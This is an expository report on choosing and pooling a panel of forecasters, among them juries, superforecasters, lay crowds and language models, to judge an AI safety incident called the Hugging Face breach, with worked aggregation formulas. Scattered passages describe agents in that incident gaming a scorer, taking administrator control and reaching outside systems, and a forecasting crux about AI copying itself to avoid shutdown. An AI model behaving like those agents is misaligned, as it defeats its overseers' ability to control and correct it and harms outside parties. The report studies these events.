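### One case, many juries

Researchers can study Posner's second reason, that different juries might decide the same case differently, by giving one case to many mock juries. In *Jury Decision Making*, Devine, Clayton and colleagues (2001) found 206 studies of deliberating juries, about two-thirds of which used mock juries. Mock juries let researchers control what jurors hear and record what they say. But many of the mock jurors were students, most studies before 1985 gave jurors written materials, and a typical study allowed only half an hour for deliberation.

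Kalven and Zeisel interviewed jurors from 225 real trials and found that the side with a majority on the first ballot won more than 90% of the time. This is one of the most robust findings about juries. Much of the variation between juries must therefore come from who happens to be on them, and we can use simple probability to calculate how large that variation can be.

Suppose 60% of eligible jurors would side with the plaintiff in a case. Suppose also that courts pick jurors at random, the initial majority always wins, and ties are equally likely to go either way. A six-person advisory jury would then find for the plaintiff 68% of the time, and a twelve-person trial jury 75% of the time. If both heard the same case, they would reach the same verdict only 59% of the time.

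The parties need to know the 75%, and they cannot learn it from a single advisory verdict. The anonymous list of jurors' views helps more, because a 4–2 split and a 6–0 split suggest different odds. Using several juries helps even more. If the court pooled the individual votes of five advisory juries, 30 people in all, the majority would favour the plaintiff about 86% of the time, and the share of votes would be a fair estimate of opinion in the population.

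Damages vary more than verdicts on liability, and in the mock-jury experiment on punitive awards by Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, deliberation made dollar amounts even less predictable. Pooling awards from several juries reduces this variation too, but only partly. Awards differ by multiples, so it makes sense to average their logarithms. Averaging *n* independent juries divides the spread of the logarithms by √*n*. Suppose about two-thirds of the juries that award anything would choose a sum between a quarter of the typical award and four times that award. If four awards are pooled, about two-thirds of the pooled figures would lie between half the typical award and double it.

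But the real trial will have one jury, and its award will vary as much as ever. If *s* is the spread of the logarithms for a single jury, the gap between the pooled figure and the real award has a spread of

*s* × √(1 + 1/*n*)

A forecast of the award based on one mock jury would typically be off by a factor of about seven. Using four mock juries would reduce that factor to just under five, and even a thousand could not bring it below four. An organiser who has pooled many panels should therefore still forecast a wide range for the award. The organiser should also separately forecast the chance that the jury awards nothing.

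### Lawyers predicting their own cases

Lawyers rely on forecasts when they advise clients to accept or refuse a settlement. In *Insightful or Wishful*, Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010) asked American lawyers with a case due for trial in the next six to twelve months what result they would count as a minimum win, and how likely they were to do at least that well. In the 481 cases whose outcomes the researchers later learned, the lawyers had given themselves a 64% chance on average, and 57% of them achieved at least their minimum.

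An average gap of seven points is tolerable, but the extreme forecasts were much further off. The 65 lawyers who gave themselves a chance of 45% or less averaged 27%, yet 48% of them met their goal. Civil lawyers who put their chances above 75% averaged 81%, but only 63% of them succeeded. The second group was over 50 points more confident than the first but succeeded only about 15 points more often.

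Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues emphasise overconfidence, but the weak discrimination is the more serious fault, because a client cannot correct for it.

Lawyers with more experience were no better calibrated. Those with more than ten years of practice averaged 63% confidence and 55% success, compared with 65% and 57% for the rest. Part of the reason may be that lawyers remember some losses as wins, which leaves them little reason to become more cautious. In the follow-up interviews, 66% said they had met their minimum goal, nine percentage points more than had done so.

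The researchers also tried a common remedy for overconfidence by asking 212 of the lawyers to think of reasons they might fail and then give a probability. These lawyers gave an average probability of 64%, the same as the others, and 18 of them declined to name any reason.

The study measured how well lawyers predicted whether they would meet their own goals for a case, which is slightly different from forecasting verdicts. Courts tried only 31% of the cases, while 59% settled, and the lawyers could affect both the result and how ambitious their goal was. They also had clients, and taking a side tends to bias a forecast. Civil plaintiffs' lawyers and defence lawyers both averaged 65% confidence, but 52% of the plaintiffs' lawyers met their goals, compared with 63% of the defence lawyers. A neutral lawyer on a review panel might do better.

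In *Predicting Civil Jury Verdicts*, Jacobson and colleagues (2011) asked lawyers and law students with no stake in the cases to estimate what juries had awarded in real lawsuits. Participants then saw another person's estimate and could revise their own. The second estimate made them more accurate, but they gave too much weight to their own and would have done better by averaging the two. This is a reason for a review panel's organiser to combine the estimates by a fixed rule instead of asking each lawyer to weigh everyone else's.

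### Simulated jurors and judges

Language models could simulate hundreds of jurors at low cost, but this is only useful if the models decide as people do, and one experiment on judges gives reason to doubt that. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a mock war crimes appeal that other researchers had given to 31 American federal judges. The materials varied in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and in whether precedent supported the lower court's decision. The human judges responded to sympathy, while GPT-4o responded to precedent, even when prompts urged it to behave more like a human judge.

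GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may imitate people better. The experiment still shows why a test of simulated juries has to measure how well they predict real verdicts. A model may reason about the law more strictly than a jury and forecast worse for that reason. A fair test would use verdicts reached after the model's training data ended, since the model may otherwise have read the result. It would also need many different cases rather than repeated runs of one case.

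### Choosing a panel for an AI case

Summary jurors say what they would decide themselves, rather than what they expect the real jury to decide. Their answer works as a forecast because they resemble the people who will sit on that jury. A panel of security engineers and alignment researchers doesn't, so its members' own verdict on OpenAI could be better informed than a jury's and still predict the jury's verdict poorly. An organiser who wants a forecast from such a panel has to ask explicitly how the court will rule.

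The alternative is to recruit people who resemble whoever will decide. If a claim over the breach goes to a jury, the best sample is people eligible for jury service in the same district, though retired judges are a closer match if a judge will decide it alone. California's emergency services office applied a statutory definition when it judged the breach, so former regulators would probably have predicted its answer better than potential jurors or retired judges.

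A panel's resemblance to a jury matters much less for questions of fact. Six people from the local jury pool have no special insight into whether a monitoring alert reached someone with authority to stop OpenAI's test. They might predict which account another jury would believe, but that jury could be wrong.

Even as a preview of a trial, a half-day hearing would suit some parts of the dispute better than others. Jacoubovitch and Moore recommended it for cases with one plaintiff and one defendant that do not depend on a particular witness's honesty. Deciding whether OpenAI's staff understood the warning signs in June may well require judging whether a particular witness is honest. The Florida lawyers trusted advisory juries most when only the amount of damages was in dispute. If OpenAI accepted that it owed Hugging Face compensation, several advisory juries could give the companies a useful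 range for the amount.

The organiser should also expect the companies to settle, in which case a forecast that depends on a verdict can't be scored. The panel can add an estimate of the chance of a settlement by a given date, which the organiser can score whether or not the companies settle.

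## AI specialists, trained forecasters and lay crowds compared

People who resemble jurors can help predict what a jury will decide, but they have no special advantage in judging what an AI system did or will do next. For those questions, an organiser could recruit AI specialists, people with a good record of forecasting on other subjects, or members of the public. Researchers have scored all three groups, though not on an AI safety incident. The best evidence comes from forecasting tournaments, because nobody can yet score the estimates given by the 272 experts in the Delphi study of AI risks.

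### The tournament of 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were specialists in subjects such as AI and climate or "superforecasters", people who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests. They forecast threats to humanity and spent four months trying to change one another's minds. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and that neither group persuaded the other much.

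Many of the 172 questions concern distant dates, but the institute has scored the first 38 in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The table gives the probabilities each group assigned to four results that AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
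|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Treating each result as a yes-or-no question gives the superforecasters a Brier score of 0.82 and the specialists 0.58, both worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. But the four misses are weaker evidence than four independent misses would be, because unexpectedly fast progress in language models caused all of them.

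The specialists did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50 and the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon would be captured from the air, and the specialists' error was larger. The specialists predicted faster technical change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. This made them more accurate only on AI, so their better AI forecasts don't prove that they understood AI better.

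The groups of participants were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The best and worst groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, so combining forecasts mattered much more than which group of participants made them. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

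Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and one extending the current trend. The institute says this is partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. A panel should probably still check what such rules predict before departing from them.

The correlations between forecasters' accuracy on near-term questions and their long-term fears were all close to zero, although the organisers had hoped that this accuracy would show whose fears to trust. A panel member's good record on near-term questions is therefore no reason to prefer their view on the risk of losing control of AI.

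More recent scores also suggest that forecasters have been too cautious about AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Company leaders have an obvious reason to predict fast progress, and anyone who habitually does so will look more accurate when progress is fast.

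### The expert panel in 2026

The institute now surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, and asks superforecasters and the public the same questions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the institute's results from April and May 2026. Some of the questions use METR's measure of the length of software tasks that an AI model can complete 80% of the time. A task's length is the time it takes a human expert to complete it.

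| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year when a model reaches eight-hour tasks (median) | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest tasks by the end of 2026 (median) | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale (mean) | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Share expecting AI to be good for the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

On the scale of impact, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Since the summer of 2025, superforecasters have raised their average forecast by 0.39 and experts by 0.20, roughly halving the gap between them. Superforecasters expected slower progress than experts in 2022, but on METR's measure they now expect slightly faster progress.

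Even so, AI progress nearly passed all three groups' end-of-year forecasts with more than seven months to go. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest tasks stood at 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence will exist before 2100 and, if it does, a 50% chance that it will arrive by 2050. The institute defined artificial general intelligence roughly as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all desk work, for no more than five times the cost. The question will resolve when more than half the panel agrees that such a system exists, so members are partly predicting each other's opinions.

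Forecasts of how other panel members will answer are easy to misread. An early LEAP survey by the Forecasting Research Institute asked what share of the panel would later describe AI progress as slow, moderate or rapid, and the institute first reported the answers as probabilities. But a member who is certain that most colleagues will choose "moderate" may still expect a quarter of them to choose "rapid", so her 25% is not an estimate of the chance of rapid progress. Readers pointed out the mistake in comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, and the institute corrected it. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* includes a further complaint that even the slowest scenario assumed contested advances, such as a type of household robot that forecasters on the website Metaculus did not expect until about 2032.

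The panel's next survey, described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, covered questions closer to an incident panel's work. The institute asked panelists to estimate the chance of an AI harm event, the losses from cybercrime, and when a major government would restrict the release of a model.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the institute also ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eleven "concerned" participants, all specialists, and eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. They read, argued online and met on video calls for eight weeks. They wanted to find *cruxes*, questions whose answers would most change their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction or the collapse of civilisation by 2100.

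The median concerned participant's estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the median sceptic's rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants did not attribute even these small changes to the arguments. Both sides had listened, since each could summarise the other's case well. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the exercise and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The concerned group and the sceptics both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outdo people at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100, but they disagreed about what would follow. Compared with the sceptics, the concerned group expected AI systems to develop dangerous goals more often, to find it easier to kill everyone, and to meet a weaker response from society. Its median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The gap narrowed when the question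 covered the next thousand years and a wider set of disasters, with the concerned group putting the probability at 40% and the sceptics at 30%.

The two sides also reasoned from different starting points. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned group was more willing to follow such arguments, and pointed out that many large mammals died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

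One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that the answer would close an average of only 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap. It added that a single question could hardly close much more of the gap, because people who expected its answer to bring them together would already disagree less.

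The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would move them more than theory. The Hugging Face breach is closer to such a demonstration than any argument is, but both sides can keep their interpretations because METR found that the agents were mainly trying to fool a scorer. Both groups also said their views would depend strongly on whether their peers changed their minds. Panel members from the same professional circle may therefore shift together, for reasons that have little to do with the incident record.

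Scientists who have tried adversarial collaboration in their own fields report somewhat more change in their beliefs. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% described some change, 24% described none, and 41% said the answer was complicated. Several said they had learned when each side's theory held. A review panel could reasonably hope for this kind of progress.

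The 2023 experiment was small, and staff at its funder, Open Philanthropy, helped find the concerned participants. Nearly all the sceptics were superforecasters, so the results can't separate a difference in worldview from a difference in training. But the results suggest that an organiser shouldn't count on discussion to reconcile a panel split between people who fear loss of control and people who don't.

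Averaging the estimates of a panel split between sceptics and concerned members gives the organiser who chooses them a lot of power over the result. On a panel of ten, replacing one sceptic at 0.12% with a concerned member at 20% raises the mean by about two percentage points, more than sixteen times the sceptic's estimate. It is better to recruit both sides, publish their estimates separately and use the meeting to discuss facts that either side could concede.

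### Lay crowds as fact-checkers

Members of the public did poorly at forecasting in the tournament, but they have done much better at rating the accuracy of news. *Scaling Up Fact-Checking Using the Wisdom of Crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) used 207 articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article, while 1,128 Americans recruited online rated its accuracy from only the headline and opening lines. The average rating from a small group with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans matched the professionals' average about as well as the professionals matched one another.

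The lay raters agreed with professional fact-checkers impressively well for people who did no research, but the fact-checkers often disagreed with each other. Their ratings correlated at about 0.62, and all three put an article in the same category only about half the time. Fact-checkers can also be wrong, so agreement with them doesn't directly measure accuracy.

Crowds found new stories harder to judge. *Moderating with the Mob* (Godel et al., 2021) compared how the public and professionals judged 135 popular articles within 72 hours of publication. The crowds did worse than the professionals, even when machine learning was used to combine the crowds' ratings. They did best when limited to people who knew a lot about politics. A panel that meets soon after an AI incident is in a similar position, since nobody has yet established a reliable account.

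More reading doesn't necessarily improve reviewers' judgements. *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase Its Perceived Veracity* (Aslett et al., 2024) found that people who searched online to check a false article became more likely to believe it. Volunteers can also be partisan in choosing what to review. *Birds of a Feather Don't Fact-Check Each Other* (Allen, Martel and Rand, 2022) found that Twitter users who chose which posts to assess were more likely to challenge their political opponents. An organiser who wants balance therefore has to pick the members and assign the cases.

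None of these experiments used anything like the records of the Hugging Face breach. People often know enough about politics and newspapers to tell when a headline sounds wrong, but few can judge whether a server log shows an agent taking administrator control. If supporters of both parties misread the log in the same way, balancing the crowd politically will not correct the error.

Larger lay crowds are less accurate when the evidence misleads most reviewers. Suppose each reviewer independently has a 55% chance of reading a log entry correctly. The majority verdict of 25 reviewers will then be right about 69% of the time. If the entry is misleading and each reviewer has only a 45% chance, the majority verdict will be right about 31% of the time with 25 reviewers and about 16% with 101.

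Lay members are more useful on questions about standards, such as whether it was reckless to resume testing on 7 July after agents had taken over an internal service. Specialists would first have to explain what the staff knew, and their explanation could easily influence the lay members' answer. Having two specialists who disagree each write a summary would reduce that risk.

### Language models as forecasters

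Language models now rival the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. In September 2026, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

Metaculus also runs a direct comparison between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots, which are forecasting programs built on language models. It takes the median forecast of each team for yes-or-no questions and computes

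score = 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

using the probabilities the teams gave to what actually happened. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots averaged −20.03. Where the professionals gave the true answer 70%, that corresponds to about 57% from the bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports an average of −0.26, which corresponds to 69.8% and is well within chance. The four best individuals were still human.

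The institute's own benchmark, ForecastBench, supports the same conclusion. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores date from 2024. Good Judgment has a stake in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute also acknowledges that the comparison grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

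A more important objection for incident panels is that some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters receive the current market price. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 forecasters and found none that reliably beat that price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Their parity on these questions may therefore show only that both can follow a good market, and a panel reviewing an incident rarely has a market to follow.

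Models are also less proven on conditional questions, such as whether agents would have attacked an outside system if every task had been solvable. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the institute found about a year earlier that models did significantly worse on these than on ordinary forecasts, and experts still thought them weaker than top superforecasters in November 2026. Tests on past events can overstate a model's skill, because it may have read the answer. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives this as a reason to doubt several earlier claims that models match human forecasters. A model asked to assess a well-known incident may similarly repeat whichever account was most common in its training data.

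### Why a hundred copies are not a hundred members

Models are cheap enough to run a hundred times on the same record, but the runs share most of their errors. The earlier calculation of how many reviewers a panel needs assumed unrelated errors. If each member's error has variance *E*, and any two members' errors have correlation *c*, the error of the average of *k* members has variance

*E* × (*c* + (1 − *c*)/*k*)

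Adding members shrinks only the second term. A panel of *k* members whose errors have correlation *c* is worth *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*c*) independent members, which never exceeds 1/*c*. A hundred copies whose errors correlate at 0.6 are worth 1.7 independent members, while ten people whose errors correlate at 0.2 are worth 3.6.

Running a model repeatedly removes the randomness in how it words and reasons through each answer, but not a gap in its training or a tendency to interpret agents' behaviour charitably. METR worried about that tendency when it used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and another hundred copies of Sol would probably have had it too.

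Using models from several companies helps only somewhat, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On four-option questions, unrelated errors would match about a third of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

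Adding weak forecasters can also make a team less accurate. In the summer tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far below the best ten. In Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, teams stopped improving once they had about ten bots. All ten leading outside builders who answered a survey had used recent OpenAI models in their final forecasts, so even the best teams probably had fewer independent views than members. One builder had added xAI's Grok because its errors differed from those of the other models he used.

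### Choosing the members

Since specialists and superforecasters scored about the same, an organiser learns more from testing candidates than from reading their CVs. The top scorers on a short test should be tested again on new questions, because they were probably lucky as well as skilled. Metaculus, for example, picked its bot team using one set of questions and compared it with the professionals on another. The questions should also resemble the panel's task, because a candidate who predicts benchmark scores well may still be poor at working out from a log why an agent acted as it did.

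The best individual candidates don't always make the best panel. Suppose two researchers from the same laboratory each have an error variance of 1, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. Averaging their estimates reduces the variance only to 0.9. Pairing one of them with an outsider whose variance is 1.5, but whose errors are uncorrelated with the researcher's, reduces it to 0.625. The outsider is the better partner until her variance exceeds 2.6, so an organiser should give up only a limited amount of individual accuracy for variety.

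A usefully varied panel on the Hugging Face breach would include security engineers, alignment researchers, people on both sides of the argument about misalignment, and perhaps one or two language models from companies other than OpenAI. Superforecasters who know little about servers could still estimate whether a regulator will act. Judging what the agents did inside Hugging Face's systems requires people who can read the logs, and the organiser should test them on logs from older incidents whose causes investigators have since established.

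## Combining the members' judgements

Panel members will give different numbers, however carefully the organiser chooses them. Suppose five members estimate the chance that, by 8 July 2026, someone with authority to stop OpenAI's test had read a report that agents had reached the internet. They answer 60%, 70%, 70%, 80% and 90%. Common rules for combining these answers give results from 70% to 85%, so an organiser who picks the rule after seeing the answers can partly choose the result. It is safer to publish the rule before the panel starts.

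### Five rules for the same answers

The *mean* adds up the estimates and divides by the number of members:

(60 + 70 + 70 + 80 + 90)/5 = 74%

The mean suits members who have all seen the same evidence and differ only through small, unrelated errors. Its Brier penalty is never worse than the average of the members' own penalties, and *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses this guarantee to justify averaging several runs of an AI forecaster. If the claim is true, the five members' penalties average 0.078 and the mean's penalty is 0.068. If it is false, the figures are 0.558 and 0.548. The gain is 0.010 either way because it always equals the variance of the estimates. A single member can still beat the mean, as the one at 90% does if the claim is true.

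The *median* is the middle answer, 70%. It doesn't depend on how far away the other answers are, so a wild guess hardly matters and a member who lies has limited influence. For the same reason, it can fail to reflect real knowledge. If the member at 90% found a log entry that almost settled the matter and moved to 99%, the median would stay at 70%.

A *trimmed mean* drops an equal number of the highest and lowest answers and averages the rest. Dropping one from each end gives (70 + 70 + 80)/3, or 73%. Like the median, it works best when outlying answers are more likely to be mistakes than to reflect evidence the other members lack.

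The *log-odds average* uses a different scale. The log odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is 0 at 50%, 2.2 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%. The organiser averages the members' log odds and converts the result back into a probability:

*L* = (0.41 + 0.85 + 0.85 + 1.39 + 2.20)/5 = 1.14

combined probability = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*L*)) = 76%

On this scale, moving from 90% to 99% counts for more than moving from 50% to 80%. That is reasonable because the first move multiplies the odds by eleven and the second by four, so the first needs stronger evidence.

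A member who says 100% has infinite log odds, which would force the panel's combined figure to 100%. Organisers therefore have to cap extreme answers, and the combined figure depends on the cap they choose. If the member at 90% had said 100% instead, a cap of 99% would give a result of 83%, while a cap of 99.9% would give 89%.

The last rule, *extremising*, multiplies the average log odds by a factor greater than 1. With a factor of 1.5, *L* becomes 1.71 and the panel's answer becomes 85%. This makes sense if members hold partly separate evidence, because together they know more than any one of them.

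| Rule | The five answers | If the 90% becomes 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 74% | 76% |
| Median | 70% | 70% |
| Trimmed mean | 73% | 73% |
| Log-odds average | 76% | 83% |
| Log-odds average, extremised by 1.5 | 85% | 92% |

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* points out that random error pushes a mean towards 50%, because the scale stops at 0 and 100. A member who ought to say 97% can err upwards by only three points but downwards by many more, so the errors don't cancel. The median avoids this problem, and the log-odds average arguably does too, which is one reason to prefer it to the mean even before any extremising.

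The other argument is theoretical. Baccelli and Stewart (2023), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, compare pooling rules with using Bayes' rule to update on each member's probability as evidence. Under certain assumptions, geometric pooling gives the same answer as Bayes' rule. For yes-or-no questions, geometric pooling is the same as averaging the log-odds. Averaging the probabilities themselves matches Bayes' rule only in trivial cases.

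A member who has no opinion but answers 50% pulls both averages towards 50%. The AI forecaster in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* records a failed run as 50%. If the other four runs give 95%, the failure lowers the mean by nine points and the log-odds average by four. An organiser can avoid this by letting members abstain.

### Shared and separate evidence

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2015) uses two coins to show why no single rule for combining estimates is always right. One coin is fair and the other has heads on both sides. Someone picks a coin at random, and two people estimate the chance that it is the two-headed one. Each sees a flip land heads. The two-headed coin always lands heads and the fair coin does half the time, so seeing heads doubles the odds from 1:1 to 2:1, and each person estimates 2/3.

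If both watched the same flip, they have one piece of evidence between them and 2/3 is the right combined answer. If they watched different flips, the odds should double twice:

1 × 2 × 2 = 4, or a probability of 4/5

Each person's answer is ln 2 in log-odds, so their average is also ln 2. If they saw the same flip, ln 2 is the right answer and the extremising factor should be 1. If they saw different flips, the right answer is 2 ln 2 and the factor should be 2. The organiser receives two answers of 2/3 in both cases, and so cannot tell from the answers alone which factor to use.

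In this example, extremising shared evidence is as harmful as failing to extremise separate evidence. When the right probability is *q* and the panel gives *p*, its expected Brier penalty rises by (*p* − *q*)². The two probabilities here are 4/5 and 2/3, so either mistake raises the penalty by (4/5 − 2/3)², or about 0.018.

Whether members share evidence matters more as the panel grows. If members start from 50% and hold entirely separate evidence, the organiser should add their log odds instead of averaging them. The five answers in the example would then give odds of 294 to 1, or 99.7%, which would be far too high if all five members had read the same report.

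Adding the members' log odds isn't always right, even when their evidence is entirely separate. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Two experts each see one flip land heads, and each puts the chance of heads tomorrow at 2/3. If they saw different flips, the right combined answer is 3/4, which multiplies their average log odds by about 1.6, whereas adding would multiply it by 2. Tomorrow's flip would stay uncertain even if the experts knew the coin's bias exactly. A forecast of a court ruling may similarly need less extremising than a judgement about what OpenAI's staff had read.

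Most panels fall between the extremes. Satopää and colleagues model a panel of *n* equally informed members, each of whom uses a share *d* of all the relevant information and has a proportion *s* of it in common with each colleague. The right factor is

*g* × √((1 − *d*)/(1 − *gd*)), where *g* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*s*)

The formula for *g* is the same as the earlier one for how many independent members a panel is worth, but with shared information in place of correlated errors. The table applies the model to the five answers, assuming that each member uses 30% of the relevant information. The first row shows 75% rather than 76% because the model uses a slightly different scale from log odds.

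| Information in common with each colleague | Factor | Combined answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 75% |
| 80% | 1.24 | 80% |
| 50% | 1.97 | 91% |

On these assumptions, a factor of 1.5 is right for members who have about two-thirds of their information in common.

Reviewers of an incident usually share much of their evidence. On the Hugging Face breach, most would rely on the reports by METR and OpenAI, which both draw on OpenAI's data. Extremising would then make the panel more confident in any mistake those data caused. The organiser should start from a factor of 1, which means no extremising, and ask for a reason to go higher.

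One good reason to extremise the average is that members can use different parts of the same record. Satopää and colleagues count information as separate if only one person uses it, even when everyone could have. An engineer who studied the server logs and a lawyer who studied the staff's messages hold partly separate evidence about who had read the report. Discussion removes much of this separation because each learns what the other found, so a modest extremising factor is easier to defend for the members' first private estimates than for the ones they give after talking. Consistent with this, Satopää and colleagues report that the average of the superforecasters, who were well informed and worked in teams, often needed little or no extremising.

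Extremising also needs a starting point, which the calculations so far have put at 50%. If the evidence moved members away from some other probability, the organiser should extremise away from that one. Writing *B* for the log odds of the starting point and *a* for the factor, the rule becomes

*B* + *a*(*L* − *B*)

Suppose staff with authority had read such a warning in 80% of comparable incidents. The panel's 76% would then mean that the evidence points slightly against the claim, and a factor of 1.5 would lower the answer to 73%. If the figure for comparable incidents were 30%, the same factor would raise the panel's 76% to 89%. Nobody has a reliable base rate for AI incidents, so the organiser may not know whether to raise or lower the panel's answer.

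Some panels need the opposite correction, a factor below 1, which *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) calls anti-extremising. The most confident civil lawyers, who gave an average 81% chance of success but succeeded only 63% of the time, would have needed a factor of about 0.4.

### How much better rules gain

The largest tests use forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers for a tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* (Powell, Satopää and colleagues, 2024) compared rules on 462 of the tournament's questions about world events, each with about 500 forecasters, and on 500 general knowledge statements, each judged true or false by about 100 people. Satopää and colleagues had earlier tested 44 superforecasters on 123 of the tournament's questions. The table gives the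 Brier scores, which are comparable only within a column because the questions differ.

| Rule | World events, all forecasters | General knowledge | World events, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.098 | 0.171 | 0.132 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.084 | 0.171 | not tested |
| Log-odds average | 0.063 | 0.135 | 0.128 |
| Extremised average | 0.061 | 0.107 | 0.123 |

Switching from the mean to the log-odds average cut the score by 36% for the general crowd but only 3% for superforecasters, for whom extremising brought the total gain to 7%. An incident panel of specialists who have read the same record and talked to each other is much more like the superforecasters, so its organiser should expect the smaller gains.

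Powell and colleagues calculated the trimmed mean in these tests by dropping 80% of the answers, 40% from each end, because this gave nearly the best scores. On a five-member panel, the same trimming would leave only the median.

Extremising beat the plain mean on about 85% of the world-event questions, but it made the occasional miss worse, and its scores varied much more from question to question. An organiser with hundreds of questions can accept a few bad misses in return for a better average. This is riskier for a panel that answers a handful of questions about one incident, because people may remember it for its worst answer.

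Half of the general knowledge statements were true, but the crowd's mean was above 50% for about three-quarters of them. Powell and colleagues suggest that the false ones sounded credible because they were made by changing a word or two in true facts. Extremising away from 50% would have made the crowd surer of many false statements, so the fitted formula also lowered every answer. A vivid account of an AI incident could mislead a panel in the same way, and a new panel has no record from which to work out the correction.

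The size of the factor is equally hard to carry over. For the world events, Powell and colleagues' formula used a factor of about 3.4, which would turn the five members' mean of 74% into 96%. *Aggregating forecasts* describes an earlier study of a similar rule that put the best factor between 1.16 and 3.92. Factors in that range would turn the panel's log-odds average of 76% into anything from 79% to 99%.

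A short track record isn't enough to set the factor reliably. If a panel's average fell on the right side of 50% on all ten of its past questions, the best-fitting factor would be infinite. It would push later forecasts to 0% or 100%, so the panel would be completely certain the first time it was wrong. Satopää and colleagues avoid the need for past questions by estimating from the forecasts how much the forecasters' information overlaps, since people with the same information tend to give similar answers. But they had at least 17 forecasts for every question, and a panel of five would provide much less evidence of overlap.

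Even a good rule for combining judgements often does worse than an individual judgement on a single question. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compared 55,463 individual forecasts from the tournament with the median of recent forecasts on the same question. The individual forecast beat the median 43% of the time, tied 9% of the time and lost 48% of the time.

Research on language models has found similar results. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports almost identical Brier scores for the mean (0.1140), the trimmed mean (0.1142) and the median (0.1138) of ten AI forecasts. All three clearly beat one forecast chosen at random. Using another AI agent to investigate why the forecasts disagreed improved substantially on the simple mean. A human panel, too, would probably gain more from finding out why one member says 60% and another says 90% than from refining the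 formula for combining their estimates.

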